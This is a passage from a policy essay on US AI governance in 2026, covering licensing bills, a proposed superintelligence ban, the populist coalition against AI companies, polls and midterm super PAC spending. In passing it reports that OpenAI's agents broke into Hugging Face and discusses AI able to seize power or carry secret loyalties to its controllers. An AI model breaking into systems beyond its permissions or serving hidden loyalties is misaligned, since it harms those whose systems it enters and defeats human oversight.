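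Trump's officials disagree about what to do with any shares. Munis reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick likes the idea of a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would rather use the shares to fund Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. The White House has not announced how large a stake it wants or how it would use one.

Sanders dismisses these plans as an attempt to "buy off the public" with about 5 per cent of the profits. A small stake could still give the government a good deal of power, because votes and vetoes matter more than the size of the stake. The administration has taken stakes in more than a dozen companies, beginning with a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which the Supreme Court refused to break up in 1920. The share was a condition of Nippon Steel's takeover of the company. A golden share typically lets its owner veto certain decisions,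 however few other shares it holds.

If officials negotiated such a share in an AI developer, the president could gain a veto without any of the safeguards in Sanders's bill, such as lists from Congress, a limit on members from one party, or published votes. A company that needs government contracts might find it hard to refuse. Shares in children's accounts would be much safer if the government could not vote them, because they would give the public some of the money without changing who controls the companies.

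### Three bills to block dangerous models

Licensing would leave the companies with their owners but let officials stop a model. Members of Congress had three main bills of this kind by early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test models | What officials could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards |
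| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that an advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block models that seem unacceptably dangerous, and limit how fast capabilities grow |

All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The president appoints the commerce secretary with the Senate's consent and can dismiss the secretary at any time, so this regulator would not have counted as independent even before the Supreme Court's ruling.

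A president could abuse licensing by holding up one company's model until the company did him a favour, or by approving a friend's model too easily. But refusing a licence would not let him train a model or change its instructions. In the Meridian example, a licensing official would be more like the judge who has to approve changes than the minister who holds the credentials. Licensing would therefore give a president much less power than Sanders's fund could.

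The SAFE AI Act would go further than a veto by letting the government make developers set and keep to limits on the growth of their models' capabilities, or on the computing power and other inputs they use. This would solve the companies' problem with antitrust law, since they would be obeying a regulator instead of agreeing among themselves. But if officials could approve a higher limit for one company than for another, they could decide who led the industry. Requiring the same limit for every company would remove most of that danger.

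#### Seeing inside and appealing

The SAFE AI Act would also have the government test models before companies use them internally. A licence needed only for release would not cover a model that a company keeps for itself. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies", but his bill relies on outside organisations for verification.

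Private testers may want to please the companies that hire them, while government testers work for the president. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses a similar plan, suggests that with only about five frontier developers, relying on government testers could be faster and provide more independence than creating a private industry of assessors. It also warns that the agency's capacity limits how well a licensing rule can work. An agency with too few engineers would have to approve models it did not understand or delay its decisions. Using both kinds of tester would cost more, but it would make it harder for either a company or a president to hide what a model does.

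The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes due process as well as civil penalties and emergency powers. Unless Congress provides otherwise, a company can usually challenge a federal agency's final decision in court, where a judge decides whether the agency followed the law and gave adequate reasons. But judges tend to defer to officials on technical questions and national security, and an emergency order could keep a model off the market during the case. Companies would be better protected if such orders expired after a short time unless the government persuaded a judge to extend them.

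Two other features of the bills would spread power more widely. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a president who told the federal regulator to do nothing could not stop California from acting. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. If injured people can sue, a president cannot end the case by firing an official.

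#### What companies already have to ask for

The Trump administration already has a good deal of influence over model releases, so a licence looks less dangerous than it would if officials had no say. Trump signed an order for voluntary government vetting of new models, and Hashim and colleagues think Schiff's licensing system would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, as Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. The force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

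These requests may be sensible. But when a company gives in to informal pressure, it may have no formal decision to challenge, and the public may never find out what officials asked for. A statute with written standards could leave the president with less freedom than he has now.

None of this would restrain the government's own use of AI. In June, Schiff introduced a separate bill, the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, to limit how the Defense Department uses AI in lethal strikes, according to the Miami Herald's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI*. It would also cover surveillance systems. A bill like this comes closer to addressing Hadshar's worry that a president could replace soldiers and officials with loyal machines, because it applies to the government as well as the companies.

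#### Whether licensing would protect the largest companies

Large companies can bear fixed costs more easily. If testing and paperwork cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1 per cent of its annual revenue, at the third-quarter rate. A developer with annual revenue of $200 million would spend 25 per cent.

Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte tried to avoid this in their July version of the FRONTIER Act, which applied only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill also sorted these developers into tiers by how much they had spent on AI over the previous three years, and the largest faced extra duties. Any company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford the paperwork, so the direct cost seems unlikely to decide who competes at the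 frontier.

A threshold based on computing power creates a different problem because training methods improve quickly. At the rate Goldstein and Salib cite, a developer two years later could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only an eighth of the computing power, well below the threshold. That helps small developers compete, but it also lets them release a model without the checks that the first company went through. Sanders's bill deals with this by having the Treasury adjust its threshold every year.

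Licensing delays might help the largest companies more than the paperwork would, especially against open-weight developers. A cautious official would take longer to approve an open model because nobody can recall it once it is released. But a licensing law that made open models much rarer would leave customers and governments more dependent on the largest companies.

Timing is the SAFE AI Act's main weakness. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. At the present pace of progress, models could by then do tasks about ten times as long as those they can do now. During those 18 months, officials could halt a model before most of the standards meant to guide them were in place.

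### Forbidding superintelligence

On 3 September, Sanders called for an immediate pause in advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Walker describes him as the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). On 23 September, he and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, 2026). The bill would also direct the government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence worldwide.

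A ban on building superintelligence would prevent anyone from holding the power it would bring, which neither public ownership nor licensing can do. This is the best argument for a ban for anyone worried about concentrated power. Officials would gain the authority to inspect and stop projects, but they would not gain a new AI system to use against their opponents. A corrupt president could still enforce the ban against one company and ignore another's violations, so outsiders would need some way to check that it was enforced evenly.

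A pause would also preserve the present distribution of power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would keep their models, data centres and customers, and would no longer risk being overtaken by newcomers. Newcomers could still catch up if the pause applied only above a certain level of capability, but a pause on all research would protect the leaders much as a cartel would.

Foreign developers could gain more. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies kept improving at the same rate, the Chinese companies would make up their average lag in about seven months and then take the lead. They might slow down without American models to learn from, and if they only caught up, power would be more dispersed. But a longer pause by the United States alone could give another government the position that Sanders wants to deny to American companies. The clause about working with other countries is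 therefore very important, but no senator can guarantee that China would agree.

In November 2026 the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and others also sued to halt frontier development. This would give the decisive power to a judge, which has some advantages, because judges explain their decisions in public and a president cannot fire a federal or state judge. But a court can normally give orders only to the parties to a case and people acting with them, so an injunction would not stop a Chinese company, a developer the plaintiffs had not sued, or a military project. The judge would also have to decide, without an agency's advice, when it was safe to lift the order.

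The wording of a ban matters too. In his September announcement, Sanders described superintelligence as a mind smarter than any human and "capable of operating independently beyond our control". That describes the AI most likely to seize power for itself. A ban worded that way might not cover the kind of AI a would-be dictator would want, because an AI that always obeyed the three people with its credentials would still be under human control.

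A government exemption would be the most dangerous gap. Defence officials would probably ask for one, arguing that other countries might cheat. If Congress agreed, private companies would have to stop while a military project continued in secret, and the president could command the only superintelligence in the country.

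## Can a populist coalition against AI companies hold together?

Congress might well exempt the military from a ban on superintelligence unless many voters objected. Any lasting limit on AI needs supporters who stay organised for years and target whoever controls the technology. AI companies had many opponents in 2026, from socialists to some of Trump's keenest supporters. Many were populists, who set ordinary people against a powerful few, but they wanted different things.

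### What each group wants

Neo-Brandeisians want to stop a few companies from controlling AI, and they distrust any rules those companies help write. The anti-monopoly writer Matt Stoller argues that letting AI companies decide how the law governs them is a more immediate danger than extinction (*Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, 2026).

Populists on the right share his dislike of the companies. According to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, they worry about lost jobs, the power of a tiny elite, and harm to children and local communities. Many draw on Christian social thought. They tend to propose limits on children's use of chatbots and on data-centre construction, but have less to offer on jobs, a subject that makes Republicans uncomfortable.

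Unions want to protect jobs and bargaining power. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, met young union members in Michigan who feared for careers they had just begun (Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But labour is divided. Teachers' unions have helped pay for campaigns against the AI industry's allies, while electricians and builders earn wages from data centres.

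People who live near proposed data centres object to higher electricity bills, heavy water use and damage to the environment. They can oppose a data centre without having a view on who should control the AI models that run there.

People worried about extinction want binding safety rules, a pause or a ban. Some work for AI companies or take money from them, which makes neo-Brandeisians suspicious. The two groups also disagree about what success would look like, since replacing one developer with four competing ones would please a neo-Brandeisian but could alarm someone who fears a race between developers.

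### The Pro-Human Assembly

Several of these groups met in Washington on 15 September 2026 at the Pro-Human Assembly. Bernie Sanders spoke, followed by Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and progressives and AI safety advocates took part (Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). The Future of Life Institute, which had called in 2023 for a six-month pause, organised the event. In March it had published 33 principles for a "pro-human movement", according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). The principles include keeping humans in charge of AI, and the institute's declaration also calls for avoiding concentrations of power.

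Sanders called AI regulation "as American as apple pie". Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Curi reports that the speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards, but not necessarily on which ones.

Their sharpest disagreement was over China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to regulation at home. These plans could conflict, since China has little reason to sign a treaty with a country trying to cripple its industry. Bannon's supporters could reply that China would be more willing to negotiate if it were falling behind.

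The next day Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who has long wanted to break up the technology giants, backed a pause on advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). Her support matters because it links the anti-monopoly cause to the fear of catastrophe. But she is on the left, as are Sanders and Casar, who unveiled their ban on superintelligence a week later, and Bannon cannot vote for that ban because he holds no office.

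### Is the alarm a sales pitch?

On the day of the assembly, The American Prospect, a left-wing magazine with strong anti-monopoly sympathies, published an attack on the alarm about AI. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, describe a "mass panic" set off by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. They think panic produces bad policy and ask why Congress does not rely on existing laws. They see the leading developers' plans to coordinate as the beginnings of a cartel.

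Sceptics on the left disagree about what the companies gain from alarm about AI. Dayen's *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?* (2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have a financial interest in slowing down. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), in Jacobin, argues that insiders talk about extinction to make their work seem worth unprecedented investment. A company could want investors' money and also want to spend it more slowly. But the two theories predict different behaviour, so sceptics can too easily treat whatever a company does as proof of its cynicism.

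Leigh Phillips answered the sceptics in the same socialist magazine with *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). He points out that many people who want precautions have nothing to sell, including independent academics and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about the risk to banks. He also points out that earlier false alarms don't rule out a real danger. Phillips has the better case on the facts, because OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, whether or not OpenAI benefited from talking about it.

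The disagreement leads to different policies. If the danger is mostly hype, the government should enforce existing antitrust and consumer laws, refuse the companies an exemption, and avoid a licensing system that the companies might help to design. If the danger is real, these measures leave a large gap, because no antitrust law stops a single company from training a dangerous model. Phillips wants organised labour and state regulation to confront the danger together.

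The two sides could still agree on a good deal. For example, both could support a law that slowed every developer while opposing a private pact among developers. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), by Garrison Lovely, argues that managing the existential risks of AI will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power. A ban on superintelligence is harder to agree on, because someone who thinks superintelligence is a marketing slogan has no reason to spend years campaigning against it.

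### The populist right and the White House

The American right has its own version of the sceptics' complaint. In *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* (2026), a column for The American Conservative, Ann Coulter argues that AI companies benefit from alarm about AI, an argument similar to Stoller's. But left and right can distrust the same company and still disagree about what to do with it. Many conservatives remember the platforms mainly for what they saw as "woke" censorship, so a promise to treat conservatives fairly might satisfy them. It would not satisfy a neo-Brandeisian.

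The populists also have rivals in their own party. The American Conservative describes a small camp of techno-optimists, including the investors David Sacks and Marc Andreessen, who want to build AI as fast as possible and beat China. They have money and allies at the top of the administration, though Sacks has left his post as Trump's AI adviser. Most elected Republicans belong to neither camp and usually side with business. The group Humans First claims to represent Trump's base, but people familiar with the administration said it had no influence in the White House (Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026)).

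Turning against AI would hurt Trump politically. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that it would break up the alliance between the technology investors and the populists. Public hostility to AI could still move the undecided Republicans, because ignoring their own voters would hurt them too.

These Republicans matter because Trump can veto bills until January 2029. If every member votes, Congress needs 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, but their majorities are well short of those numbers. Any law that Trump opposes will therefore need many Republican votes.

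A coalition needs less agreement to block a policy than to pass one. For example, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Nathan Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes Trump's December 2025 order telling his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold money from them. A Republican who wants to protect children and a Democrat who wants to protect workers can both defend a state's right to pass its own law without agreeing on what the law should contain.

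### What the polls measure

Polls in 2026 gave very different impressions of how much voters cared about AI, mainly because they asked different things.

| Subject of the question | Result | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Building an AI data centre in the respondent's own community | Seven in ten opposed | Gallup, May |
| The most important issue facing the country | 3 per cent chose AI data centres | NBC, October |
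| How much AI and data centres affected the respondent's vote | 56 per cent called them a crucial or major factor | NBC exit poll, November |
| What drove the respondent's vote | 1 per cent chose AI, the lowest of all the options | Cygnal, November |

The Gallup figure comes from Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) compares the two NBC polls, and Mills reports the result from Cygnal, a Republican firm.

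The last three results are compatible. Someone worried about electricity bills might name the cost of living as the top issue and also say that data centres affected their vote. AI therefore looks trivial when people can choose only one issue, even though it looks important when they rate it separately. A politician should conclude that many voters dislike what the AI industry is doing but few will vote on that alone.

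None of these questions measures support for a breakup, public ownership or a ban. Cygnal came a little closer by asking which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, and voters put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies. But a crackdown could mean anything from a fine to nationalisation.

In a poll of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, 64 per cent wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or none ever. The institute campaigns for such a ban, and the figure combines people who would accept a safe system with people who would accept none.

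Breakups may be less popular than the public mood towards Big Tech suggests. In a November 2025 poll by David Shor, the seven largest technology companies had an average net favourability of +34, while "Big Tech" scored −2 (Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*). The figures appear in a report from a coalition that is funded by technology companies and has an interest in publicising them. Even so, someone who resents Big Tech may still like Amazon, and a court can only order the breakup of particular companies.

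### The money in the midterms

Super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the 2026 congressional elections, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Super PACs may spend without limit on elections but may not give money to candidates. Those that support light regulation spent $27.9 million of the $72.3 million, and those that support stricter rules spent $44.4 million. Another tracker puts the total at $79 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

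The largest group on the industry's side was Leading the Future. Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The group wants a single national law to override state laws. It entered three competitive general-election races and lost all of them. In South Carolina, it spent $4.8 million, according to press reports, to help Senator Darline Graham. She lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" during the race.

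Much of the money used to oppose Leading the Future also came from an AI company, Anthropic, which gave $40 million to the nonprofit arm of Public First. Public First wants binding rules for frontier developers and backed candidates in both parties. The Democrats it backed won, but most of the Republicans lost, so the attempt to build support for AI safety among Republicans in Congress had little success.

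Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, wanted to punish politicians for siding with the industry. Their backers included technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. Tomorrow Together targeted six candidates and Guardrails Alliance targeted five, including Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who was on both lists. All ten candidates lost. But nine of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effects of the money and of the Democratic wave are hard to separate.

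The same caution applies to Newsweek's finding that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose their seats had records favourable to AI. The finding means little unless we know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. According to Reason, Democrats whose advertisements featured data centres tended to do worse than those whose advertisements did not. Reason suggests that the issue was less useful to Democrats because Republicans had also turned against data centres.

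The June primary for New York's 12th District is also hard to interpret. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future may have helped defeat Bores without gaining an ally.

The elections show that the AI industry's political spending can fail, but not that it will keep failing. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $72.3 million in less than ten hours, so the companies could spend many times more in 2028 with little effect on their finances. The opposition also depends awkwardly on Anthropic, which pays for much of the campaign for stricter rules. If Guardrails Alliance succeeds in making AI money "politically toxic", candidates may have to refuse Anthropic's money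 too.

### Why data centres?

The industry's clearest defeats were local. On 3 November voters in ten states went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, approving 27 that restricted or opposed them and rejecting 13 that would have helped to build them. Mills reports that the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes. These results are the best evidence that the coalition exists among voters as well as conference speakers.

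Data centres are easy targets because people can see them, but blocking one may not change who controls AI. If a town refuses one, the company can build elsewhere, and the same executives will still decide what its models do. If hundreds of towns refuse, computing power becomes scarcer, which gives companies that already own data centres an advantage over newcomers and could protect the firms the protesters dislike.

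Politicians can also weaken the coalition by addressing only its complaint about electricity bills. The American Conservative reports that many moderate Republicans want data centres to pay extra for electricity or generate their own. That is a sensible policy, but it would not give anyone a say over the models. A coalition built mainly on electricity prices might lose many of its members once the companies agreed to pay.

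However, the anger seems to be about more than bills. Mamo thought voters were upset that the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control. In Cygnal's focus groups, some people called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether companies would use them for surveillance. Hearing that data centres also run Netflix and satellite navigation did little to persuade them. These people are worried about who holds power, even though all they can vote against is a data centre.

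Data centres are also a better target than they first appear, because a company cannot train a frontier model without somewhere to put its chips. Refusals in enough places would slow every developer, which is what people worried about extinction want. States could also use permits to bargain, for example by allowing a data centre only if independent auditors can check the models trained there for secret loyalties. Companies would look for a state with weaker conditions, much as the trusts moved their charters to New Jersey, but a data centre is harder to move than a charter because it needs land and a great deal of electricity.

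Local voters need someone to turn their refusals into conditions that deal with control of AI, and few politicians have tried. Casar has started on a related problem by looking for common ground with libertarian Republicans on surveillance, according to Axios. Limits on surveillance would be especially useful because they could restrain the government as well as the companies.

### What happens when nobody needs the workers?

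Popular movements have usually relied on strikes, on the government's need for taxpayers, and on votes. Automation could weaken all three.

Strikes could stop working well before AI can replace every worker. Suppose a strike costs a company $10 million a day, and its workers can afford to stay out for 30 days. If they want a pay rise that would cost $100 million, the company should give in, because holding out would cost it $300 million. If AI can keep 80 per cent of the business running, holding out costs only $60 million, and the company can wait for the workers' savings to run out. In this example, the strike stops working once AI can keep two-thirds of the business running.

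Workers can gain power from automation if the work left to them is indispensable. An AI system might do 95 per cent of a company's work and still stop when technicians refuse to repair the data centre, so those technicians would have more power than before. AI researchers would too, and more than 1,200 of them signed the July petition for tools to slow AI down. But a company can buy off a small group much more cheaply than a large one, and highly paid researchers may not represent the interests of cashiers or drivers.

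Taxes give people less leverage if governments come to depend on AI revenue, as Hadshar fears. Consumers could still boycott a company, as the hatters' union did in Danbury, but only while they have money to spend and the company needs their business. A boycott would be less of a threat to a company that sells mostly to other firms or to the military.

Voting power should last longer, because people don't need to work to vote. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. This is good evidence that a group can keep its political power after employers stop needing its labor. But those democracies still depend on workers, including the soldiers and officials who carry out election results, and nobody has seen what happens to pensioners' influence when hardly anyone works.

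Job losses could also make the coalition larger. A programmer who ignored the data-centre protests might join them after being laid off. Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, expects AI to drive elections for years to come. But a larger coalition would still have to decide what to demand. Asked how policymakers should respond to workers' fears, Mamo admitted that nobody had a robust set of answers yet.

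The coalition would do better to act while people still have this leverage. In 2026 voters could defeat well-funded candidates, and companies still needed towns, builders and staff. If the coalition waits for Trump to leave office in January 2029, workers may have much less to bargain with, because at the present pace AI will by then handle tasks about 25 times as long as it can now.
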